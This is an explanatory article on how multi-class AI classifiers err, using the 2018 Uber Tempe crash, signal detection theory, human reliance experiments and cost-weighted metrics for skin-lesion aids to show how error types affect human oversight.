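# Kinds of error in multi-class AI classifiers and their effect on human reliance and oversight

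## What changes when a classifier has more than two categories

A multi-class classifier assigns each input to one of three or more categories. Examples include a program that names the disease in a medical image and the part of a self-driving car that sorts nearby objects into vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. A smoke alarm, which has only two outputs, can fail only by staying silent during a fire or sounding when there is none. A classifier with more categories can also detect that something is there but give it the wrong name. Whether this error matters to the people who use or supervise these systems is a question for psychology as much as for engineering. A fatal accident in 2018 illustrates the error.

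### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An experimental system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, while an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

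The system's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her until the collision but never labelled her correctly. It had three named categories (vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle) plus "other" for unknown objects, and its output was as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
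| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

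The labels mattered because the system used them to predict where objects would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. As a result, at nearly every relabelling the system treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. Labelling her a pedestrian would not have guaranteed a correct prediction, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. But it could project a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed if the label stayed the same from one moment to the next.

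The system registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system alerted the operator only after that delay, 0.2 seconds before impact, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds.

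The crash had causes beyond the classifier. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and found separately that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from a system that could fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. In the company's own simulation, the newer version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had made other changes by then, including to how the system treated jaywalkers, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change to label handling. The case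 does show that a system can detect a pedestrian for more than five seconds without ever classifying her correctly.

### Yes-or-no detection

Signal detection theory, the standard theory of error under uncertainty, starts from a simpler case, a yes-or-no question. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a foggy street at night, where you hear what might be footsteps, see what might be an outline, and have to decide whether someone is there. There are four possible outcomes. If someone is there, answering yes is a hit and answering no is a miss. If the street is empty, yes is a false alarm and no is a correct rejection. In the medical example in Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, a diagnostic program misses when it fails to identify a tumour, and raises a false alarm when it tells the radiologist about a tumour that doesn't exist.

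How often each outcome occurs depends on two separate things: sensitivity, which is how well the evidence separates the two states of the world, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before saying yes. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates why the distinction matters with two imaginary people taking a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces she saw earlier and correctly rejects 84% of the new ones. The other says "old" much more readily, so he recognises 98% of the old faces but also accepts half of the new ones. Under the theory's usual assumptions about how the evidence varies, their sensitivity is identical, so she scores 84% correct and he scores 74% because their criteria differ, not because her memory is better.

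An observer can have good reasons to move the criterion. As Landy explains, it should depend on how common the target is and on what each outcome is worth. These can pull in opposite directions. An airport screener almost never meets a bomb, which argues for demanding strong evidence, but a missed bomb is a catastrophe, which argues for acting on weak evidence. (A warning about vocabulary: doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which moves with the criterion. The psychologists' sensitivity does not.)

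### The confusion matrix

A clinic might use a computer aid that labels photographs of skin lesions as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), ordinary mole, or harmless keratosis (a thickening of the skin). A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often the aid gave each label for each true category. The one below has descriptions in place of counts.

| What the lesion is | Aid answers "melanoma" | Aid answers "mole" | Aid answers "keratosis" |
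|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | correct | cancer passes for a mole | cancer passes for a keratosis |
| Ordinary mole | mole passes for cancer | correct | mole passes for a keratosis |
| Harmless keratosis | keratosis passes for cancer | keratosis passes for a mole | correct |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal of the confusion matrix. Every other cell counts wrong-category errors, in which the classifier names one category when the truth is another. Accuracy is the percentage of all answers that lie on the diagonal. It doesn't reflect how the errors are spread over the other cells, so two aids with equal accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

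Adding categories increases the number of those cells. With K categories, each true category has K − 1 possible wrong answers, which makes K(K − 1) possible errors: 2 for two categories, 6 for three and 42 for seven. Picking one category as the target always turns the task back into a yes-or-no problem. If the clinic cares only about melanoma, the two errors in the top row become misses and the two in the first column become false alarms. The last two, where the aid confuses moles and keratoses, stop counting as errors because the correct answer is "not melanoma" in both cases. With seven categories, 30 of the 42 possible errors disappear. This simplification may be sensible, but the result depends on the choice of target. A melanoma that the aid labels as a mole is a miss for someone looking for cancers and a false alarm for someone looking for moles.

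With more than two categories, the doctor and the aid can also disagree and both be wrong. If the only possible answers are "melanoma" and "not melanoma" and the two differ, exactly one of them is right, so a doctor who finds out that the aid is wrong knows the answer. With three categories, the doctor may say "mole" and the aid "keratosis" when the lesion is a melanoma. For any given lesion, the two can disagree in six ways, and in two of these neither is right, though how often each happens depends on how good the doctor and the aid are. A doctor who correctly rejects the aid's label still has two candidates left, and a doctor who gives up her own answer for the aid's may be replacing one error with another. An experiment with two categories can't produce this case, however many people take part, so its findings about people who change their minds don't cover switches from one wrong answer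 to another.

Finally, a wrong label can lead to the right action. If the clinic biopsies suspected melanomas and leaves everything else alone, a patient whose keratosis the aid calls a mole still gets the right care. The mix-up would matter more at a clinic that photographs moles every year to look for changes. So the harm depends on what people do with the labels, which the matrix doesn't show.

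The Tempe crash shows the same point more clearly. The system classified the pedestrian as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact and predicted that she would move along the next lane, out of the car's path. It classified her as a bicycle again at 1.2 seconds and predicted that the car would hit her. The classification error was the same both times, but the first prediction was badly wrong and the second was right, though too late to help. Uber's setup switched off Volvo's own collision-avoidance system during automated driving. According to NTSB, that system could brake for either a pedestrian or a cyclist, cutting the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, so confusing the two would presumably have made little difference. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the crash with the system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10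 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

### Trust, reliance and oversight

Studying how these errors affect people requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output decide or change one's answer. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See argue that trust influences reliance, particularly when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely.

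A doctor's opinion of the lesion aid influences whether she follows it but doesn't determine it. A doctor who rates the aid poorly may still follow it at the end of a long day, and one who rates it highly may overrule it on a lesion she feels sure about. Having more than two categories also makes reliance harder to define. Suppose the aid answers "keratosis" but the doctor thinks the lesion is a mole and leaves it alone, as she would a keratosis. Whether she relied on the aid depends on whether the experimenter records diagnoses or treatments.

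Research on alarms uses "reliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means not acting when the alarm is silent, and "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it. The operator in Tempe seems to have done both on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert signalled that the driving system was disengaging, and she took the wheel within three seconds, which is compliance. In the minutes that followed, she took long looks at the phone while no alert sounded. This fits reliance on silence, although the NTSB calls it an effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails.

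Even specialists mix these terms up. Zuniga and colleagues reverse the usual meanings, using "reliance" for agreeing with a program that flags a tumour and "compliance" for agreeing when it finds none. The terms are also hard to apply to a multi-class classifier. The lesion aid labels every photograph, so it has no silent state, and someone has to decide which labels count as an alarm before either term applies.

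Oversight means checking a system's outputs and stopping or correcting the wrong ones, whether a person or another system does it. An overseer only has to realise that something is wrong to stop a bad output, but needs to know the right category to correct it. With more than two categories, an overseer can know that a label is wrong without knowing which one is right. Uber had mainly asked its operator to stop bad outputs. Her duties were to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and foot near the controls, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB notes that Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and not because the system had misclassified an object. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so she probably couldn't have seen the labels changing, but she didn't need to, because anyone looking at the road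 could have seen a person crossing it.

Researchers sort wrong-category errors in four main ways. The first uses only misses and false alarms, on the view that once the category that matters is chosen, sensitivity and criterion describe everything about the errors that affects users. The second keeps the cells of the confusion matrix separate and weighs each pair of categories by the harm the mistake does. The third sorts errors by their cause and by whether a person looking at the same input could see that the answer is wrong. The fourth sorts them by how they combine with the person's own answer, since the same wrong label may mislead a doctor who was right, confirm one who was already wrong, or replace one mistake with another.

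## The view that misses and false alarms are enough

The argument for counting only misses and false alarms is that people use a classifier's answers to choose between a few actions. A dermatologist may know dozens of names for a spot on the skin, but often has only two options, to cut it out or to leave it. Sorting every category into "dangerous" and "not dangerous" then loses only details that nobody would have acted on. If there are three options, such as operate, monitor or discharge, a defender of this view can split the decision into two yes-or-no questions (whether to operate and, if not, whether to monitor) and count misses and false alarms for each.

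Another argument starts from the overseer's job and doesn't depend on picking a dangerous category. However many labels a classifier can give, the person checking it has to accept or reject the one in front of her. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they propose analysing it with signal detection theory. The "signal" here is the system's mistake rather than a tumour. Rejecting a wrong label is a hit, accepting a wrong label is a miss, and rejecting a right label is a false alarm. (Accepting a right label is, confusingly, a "correct rejection", because the overseer correctly reports no error.) Sensitivity and the criterion keep their usual meanings. Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, although someone must first choose a standard of fairness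 to decide which outputs count as errors.

This argument is stronger than the one about dangerous categories, because the yes-or-no choice is part of the overseer's task rather than imposed by the analyst. It also has a practical use, since an overseer who can't see the errors needs better information, while one who sees them but hesitates to report them needs different instructions or incentives. But the argument applies only to stopping a wrong output, not to correcting it.

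### Two numbers for an overseer

Signal detection theory summarises an overseer's performance with two numbers, which come from her hit rate H and her false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The second, c, measures the criterion. It is 0 for someone with no leaning toward yes or no, negative for someone who says yes readily, and positive for someone who demands strong evidence.

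Suppose an overseer rejects 90% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. Then z(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84, so d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ −0.22. A colleague who rejects 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones has the same d′ but a c of about +0.22, so the two differ only in their criterion. If the classifier produces 1,000 labels and 50 of them are wrong, the first overseer misses 5 wrong labels and rejects 190 right ones, while the second misses 10 and rejects 95. Which overseer does better depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless rejection.

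The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread whether or not there is an error. They compute d′ and the criterion from just two rates, so a single pair of rates can't show whether the assumption holds. Its support comes from long use. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) reports that thousands of applications have confirmed that strengthening a signal mostly changes d′, while changing the rewards and penalties mostly moves the criterion.

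### Measuring how much someone uses an aid

The same theory can measure how much a person uses an aid. If she takes an alarm seriously, she should need less evidence of her own to say yes when it sounds, and more when it is silent. She then has two cutoffs, and the distance between them shows how much weight she gives the aid. If she ignores the aid, the distance is zero. Meyer used this approach in 2001, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applied it in an experiment with 60 students. The 2019 paper treats the distance as a measure of trust, though strictly it measures reliance.

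The students played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a population of defective items or one of intact items. Defective items tended to be taller. A light showed the aid's classification, red for defective and green for intact. Douer and Meyer adjusted the overlap between the two populations so that half the students had a d′ of 1 on their own and half had 2.3. Each student completed 100 trials with an aid whose d′ was 1 and 100 with an aid whose d′ was 2.3.

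The theory gives the best cutoff as a ratio, β. The student should reject an item when the rectangle's height is at least β times as likely for a defective item as for an intact one.

β = [P(intact) / P(defective)] × [(value of correct acceptance − value of false alarm) / (value of hit − value of miss)]

In the experiment, 40% of the items were defective. Students gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for rejecting an intact item and lost 2 for accepting a defective one. Without an aid, β was therefore (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1. A red light from the better aid raised the chance of a defect from 40% to 82%, which lowers β to about 1/7, and a green light cut it from 40% to 9%, which raises β to about 7. The best cutoff's distance from the neutral point on the evidence scale is the natural logarithm of β divided by the student's d′. For a student with a d′ of 1, the best cutoffs lie about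 1.95 standard deviations on either side of the neutral point, or 3.9 apart. For a student with a d′ of 2.3, they are only 1.7 apart, because she needs the aid less.

| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Best distance between cutoffs | Observed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

With the better aid, the less accurate students moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. Their combined d′ was 2.0, below the aid's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

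However, the measure doesn't show how people reach their answers. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) point out in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with an aid will produce two different cutoffs. For example, people could decide alone and then toss a coin whenever the aid disagrees. In the paper's experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to the two least efficient of the seven strategies modelled. Both of these studies used two-category tasks.

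### What misses and false alarms do to behaviour

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance on silence implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students in four groups. Dixon and colleagues published the study in *Human Factors* in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep up with a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures happened in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid and another had a perfect voice alert. A third had an aid that caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth had an aid that never gave a false alarm but caught only 8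 failures.

Both flawed aids were therefore right on 60% of trials. They also had the same d′, about 1.4, and differed only in their criterion, which was about −1.5 for one and +1.5 for the other. These values count a perfect score as half an error, as Dixon and colleagues did when they adjusted the students' scores. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
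|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d′ for detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time to failures, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | none given | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took more than four times as long. Dixon and colleagues attribute this delay to students double-checking the gauge.

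Unexpectedly, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worse even before any alarm or failure. That aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but they evidently didn't. Their average tracking error in that period was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Misses harmed only reliance on the aid's silence, while false alarms also harmed compliance with its alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had seen a similar effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights and found that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

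Caution is warranted because each group had only eight students, one of whom Dixon and colleagues excluded, and the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant. The students' answers also showed a different pattern from their tracking. When the aid was correctly silent, 92% of answers in the false-alarm group agreed with it, against 82% in the miss group. So the harm that false alarms did to reliance on silence appeared in where students put their attention, not in what they answered.

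Dixon and colleagues suggest several explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times and the miss-prone aid only 8, so the interruptions alone may have disrupted tracking. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses and may damage trust in the aid generally. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the second explanation in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* by making both errors equally noticeable. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red or green light came on before every aided image, and students received feedback after every answer. Students also worked without the light, so the researchers could split the distance between the red-light and green-light cutoffs into two parts. The shift from the unaided cutoff after a red light measured compliance, and the shift after a green light measured reliance.

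Students relied on the green light when 95% of red lights were correct, but stopped using it when only 75% were, even though the green light was right 90% of the time in both groups. So noticeability can't be the whole explanation. But the aid with more false alarms was also worse overall, with a d′ of 1.93 against 3.03, and students may have been reacting to that. In the other half of the experiment, the accuracy of the green light varied and the two aids differed in d′ by the same amount, but compliance with the red light didn't change.

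*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable, in a simulation where 68 participants monitored drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Ratings of trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or to false alarms, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the silence of the false-alarm-prone one. This looks closer to Meyer's original prediction than the results of Dixon and colleagues do, but the two experiments are compatible. Jackson and colleagues' result compares two flawed aids, while the striking result in the earlier study comes from comparing a false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one. False alarms could reduce reliance on silence while misses reduce it more, which would also fit the 92% and 82% agreement rates.

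The split between misses and false alarms therefore predicts behaviour that trust ratings alone would not, at least in some tasks. When Zuniga and colleagues gave students aids with equal d′ but different criteria, though, all groups responded to nearly every alarm, perhaps because checking took little effort. These experiments show that the balance between misses and false alarms matters, but they all used two categories, so they couldn't have shown whether a third kind of error matters too.

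### What the reduction loses

Even when an overseer only accepts or rejects labels, her overall scores can hide important differences between errors. Suppose she rejects 98% of obviously wrong labels, 50% of subtly wrong ones and 10% of right ones. If 80% of the classifier's errors are obvious, she catches 88% of all errors and her d′ is about 2.5. If an update removes most of the obvious errors, so that they make up only 20% of the total, she catches 60% and her d′ falls to about 1.5. d′ alone would suggest that she had become worse at her job, although only the mix of errors had changed.

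The mathematics of trading one error for another also becomes much harder with more categories. With two categories, a single graph is enough to show the trade-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves and sensitivity stays fixed. Ashby and Wenger show that the area under the curve is the probability of picking the signal when shown a signal and a non-signal side by side. For a d′ of 2.12, this is about 93%.

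With K categories, there are K(K − 1) error rates. To trade them off, a designer must give each a weight, but only the relative weights matter, which leaves K² − K − 1 independent choices. The ROC curve becomes a surface with that many dimensions, which is 1 for two categories, 5 for three and 41 for seven. Moving a single criterion between "dangerous" and "not dangerous" traces only one curve on this surface. For example, a single criterion can't represent a change that makes a lesion aid confuse melanomas with moles less often but with keratoses more often.

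General recognition theory extends signal detection theory to whole confusion matrices. Ashby and Wenger trace it to work by the psychologist Wilson Tanner in 1956, which Ashby and James Townsend generalised in 1986. It replaces the single scale of evidence with a space of two or more dimensions, such as a skin lesion's darkness and the raggedness of its border. Because perception is noisy, repeated looks at the same lesion produce a cloud of points. Boundaries divide the space into regions, one for each answer. The proportion of melanomas that a doctor calls moles is the share of the melanoma cloud that falls in the "mole" region.

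Two categories may be confused because their clouds overlap, so that no boundary could separate them well, or because the boundary is in a poor place. This is the old distinction between sensitivity and criterion, but now it can differ from one pair of categories to the next. The model is also more complex. A criterion can divide a line in only a few sensible ways, but infinitely many kinds of boundary could divide a plane. The dimensions can also interact, for instance if a darker lesion makes its border look more ragged. In general, there is no longer a single d′ to report.

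Ashby and Wenger also explain that some mistakes go unrecorded when an experimenter offers fewer answers than there are things to recognise. Someone who mistakes one item for another in the same category still gives the same answer. A choice between "dangerous" and "not dangerous" hides mistakes in this way. Ashby and Wenger therefore recommend tasks with fewer answers than items for studying how people decide, and tasks with a separate answer for each item for studying what people perceive.

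A different problem is that the truth may not be a clear yes or no. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, by Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, gives the example of air traffic control. At low cruising altitudes, two aircraft are officially in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may still treat a gap of 8 miles as fairly urgent when many planes are climbing and descending, and a gap of 6 miles in level flight as of little concern.

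In their method, the analyst first gives each event a number between 0 and 1 for how far it counts as a signal, and does the same for each response. A rule then divides each event among hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. An event that is 0.8 of a conflict and gets a response of 0.5 counts as 0.5 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.2 of a correct rejection. The analyst adds up these fractions to get hit and false-alarm rates, and uses those to calculate sensitivity and bias. The results depend on how the analyst assigns the initial numbers. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that these choices can look arbitrary, though they think measurable quantities like distance reduce the problem. The method suits a lesion that is partway to becoming cancerous, or a label that is only slightly wrong. But it still places everything on one scale, so it can't distinguish a melanoma labelled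 as a mole from a melanoma labelled as a keratosis.

Defenders of the two-error view can grant all of this and reply that the richer methods are impractical. Douer and Meyer say that one advantage of studying two-category aids is that the calculations are relatively simple to do and interpret. The richer methods also need more data. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the students with flawed aids encountered 32 errors of one kind. A classifier with seven categories can make 42 kinds of error, so encountering each kind 32 times would take 1,344 errors. Even if the aid were right only 60% of the time, that would take 3,360 trials, or 28 hours at 30 seconds per trial.

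Researchers can recover some of the lost detail by repeating the reduction with each category as the target in turn. Seven categories then give seven hit rates and seven false-alarm rates, which are far easier to manage than 42 separate error rates. These rates still don't show which categories the aid assigned to the melanomas it missed. The reply is a good reason to run experiments with two categories, but it isn't evidence that people respond to only two kinds of error. Analysts also need to know how much harm each confusion does before they can decide which categories are safe to merge.

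## The view that errors should be sorted by category pair and cost

Two AI aids can be equally accurate even though one is far more dangerous than the other. In an invented example, a clinic tests two aids on the same 1,000 skin lesions: 700 moles, 200 harmless keratoses and 100 melanomas. Each aid labels 900 of them correctly. The clinic assigns a cost of 100 to a missed melanoma, 5 to a harmless lesion labelled as melanoma, and 1 to a mix-up between moles and keratoses.

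| What the lesion is | Aid's label | Cost per error | Errors by Aid A | Errors by Aid B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | keratosis | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Mole | melanoma | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Keratosis | mole | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Keratosis | melanoma | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Melanoma | mole | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Melanoma | keratosis | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Total errors | | | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost | | | 1,090 | 5,090 |

The total cost of Aid B's errors is almost five times that of Aid A's, because Aid B misses 50 melanomas and Aid A misses 10. On this view, an error rate means little without knowing which category the aid mistook for which, and the cost of each mistake.

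The labels given to missed melanomas can matter as well as the number missed. Someone who holds the two-error view could also notice the difference above, by treating melanoma as the target and comparing hit rates of 90% and 50%, but hit rates don't show which labels the missed melanomas received. *Multi-paradigm Vision Transformer ensemble with regional attention and MLP meta-fusion* compares several image classifiers on a set that included 883 melanomas. ViT-Base missed 21, labelling eight as moles and eight as benign keratoses. DeiT-Small missed 27, labelling 20 as moles and five as keratoses. At a clinic that photographs moles every year and ignores keratoses, a melanoma labelled as a mole would be checked again. DeiT-Small might therefore do less harm there despite missing more melanomas, although the counts are too small to be sure.

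The most frequent confusion also may not be the most harmful. A classifier in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* labelled 30.3% of actinic keratoses (rough patches that can turn cancerous) as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads. It labelled 14.2% of melanomas as moles. The first error probably leads to an unnecessary biopsy, but the second can leave a dangerous cancer untreated.

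### What the standard measures leave out

Researchers usually summarize a confusion matrix with a few standard measures. Recall is the percentage of a category's lesions that the aid labels correctly, so recall for melanoma is the hit rate. Precision is the percentage of lesions with a given label that belong to that category. Aid B labels 60 lesions as melanoma and is right about 50 of them, so its precision for melanoma is 83% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

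These measures can be averaged over categories in two common ways. A macro average is the unweighted mean of the categories' scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A micro average pools all the decisions before computing the score. If every lesion gets exactly one label, each error is a miss for one category and a false alarm for another, so micro-averaged precision and recall both equal accuracy.

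Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects accuracy for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the proportion of labels that would be right if the aid assigned them at random but used each label as often as it does now. For Aid A it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.541, so κ = (0.9 − 0.541) / (1 − 0.541) ≈ 0.78.

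| Measure | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Micro-averaged precision and recall | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Macro-averaged precision | 89.7% | 86.9% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Recall for melanoma | 90% | 50% |

Kappa barely separates the two aids, because it treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa fixes this for categories that have a natural order, such as five grades of an eye disease:

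weighted κ = 1 − Σ w(i,j)·O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j)·E(i,j)

Here O(i,j) is the proportion of cases with true grade i and label j, E(i,j) is the proportion expected by chance, and w(i,j) is a penalty. Analysts often use the squared distance between the grades as the penalty, so an error of one grade counts 1 and an error of four grades counts 16. Before the correction for chance, grading 16 eyes one grade off therefore adds the same penalty as grading one eye four grades off. The penalty is also the same in both directions, although grading a severe case as mild is usually worse than the reverse.

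Macro-averaged recall does separate the aids, but partly by luck. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that using it amounts to weighting errors more heavily the rarer the true category is. In the invented clinic, an error on a melanoma counts seven times as much as an error on a mole because moles are seven times as common. But rare lesions aren't always dangerous. The test set in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* contained 171 melanomas and 44 dermatofibromas, which are harmless nodules, so macro-averaged recall would penalise an error on a dermatofibroma almost four times as heavily as an error on a melanoma.

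Specificity, the percentage of lesions outside a category that the aid does not assign to it, tends to be high when there are many categories, because most lesions lie outside any given category and most of those are easy to rule out. Aid B's specificity for melanoma is 98.9% even though it misses half the melanomas. *Multiclass Classification of Pigmented Skin Lesions Using a Multimodal Large Language Model* reports a macro-averaged specificity of 98.2% on its test set, but precision and recall of about 86%.

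Ferrer shows that when two systems' errors have the same total cost, the F1 score favours the system that assigns the target label more often, correctly or not. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls averaging F1 over categories a bad practice, because the system makes one decision per case and the average treats it as separate yes-or-no decisions. The same objection applies to the two-error view's workaround of taking each category as the target in turn.

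### Expected cost and the least-cost rule

Ferrer and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* both recommend expected cost instead. It is the average cost per case:

expected cost = Σ P(i)·R(i,j)·c(i,j)

P(i) is how common category i is, R(i,j) is the proportion of category i cases that get the label j, and c(i,j) is the cost of that outcome. The costs form a table with the same layout as the confusion matrix. If every error costs 1, the expected cost equals the error rate. With the clinic's costs, the expected cost per lesion is 1.09 for Aid A and 5.09 for Aid B.

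To judge whether a cost is high, Ferrer divides it by the cost of the best system that always gives the same answer. At the clinic, labelling every lesion as a mole would cost 10,200, and labelling every lesion as a melanoma would cost 900 × 5 = 4,500. Aid A's ratio is therefore 1,090 / 4,500 ≈ 0.24, but Aid B's is 1.13. By the clinic's own costs, labelling every lesion as a melanoma would be better than using Aid B, even though Aid B is 90% accurate.

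The result also depends on how common each category is. Because the formula keeps P(i) separate from R(i,j), an analyst can replace the proportions in the test set with the ones she expects in practice. Suppose only 10 lesions in 1,000 are melanomas, 770 are moles and 220 are keratoses, and both aids keep their error rates for each category. Aid A then costs 199 and Aid B costs 599. The best constant answer is now "mole", which costs 1,220, so Aid B is now worth using.

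Costs can guide an aid's answers as well as its evaluation. Most classifiers first compute a probability for each category and then choose an answer. The least-cost rule is to choose the category j that minimises

Σ p(i|x)·c(i,j)

where p(i|x) is the probability that input x belongs to category i. Suppose the aid gives a lesion a 90% chance of being a mole, 4% of being a keratosis and 6% of being a melanoma. The expected costs are:

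- "mole": 0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.04
- "keratosis": 0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.90
- "melanoma": 0.94 × 5 = 4.70

The aid should answer "melanoma", even though a mole is 15 times as likely. With these costs, "melanoma" is the best answer whenever its probability is at least roughly 5%. If all errors cost the same, the best answer is the most probable category, as *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes.

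The answers don't have to be categories either. Ferrer gives the example of a brain scan that either shows a tumour or doesn't, where the possible decisions are to operate, send the patient home or do more tests. This approach handles the three actions together, without splitting the choice into a series of yes-or-no questions.

There is some evidence that costs help in practice. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* used a table of rewards and penalties to train a model on top of an ordinary classifier. Dermatologists had filled in the table for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with seven possible diagnoses. Recall for melanoma rose to 79.5%, mainly because the new model recognised melanomas that the ordinary classifier had labelled as moles. Average accuracy was 79.2%.

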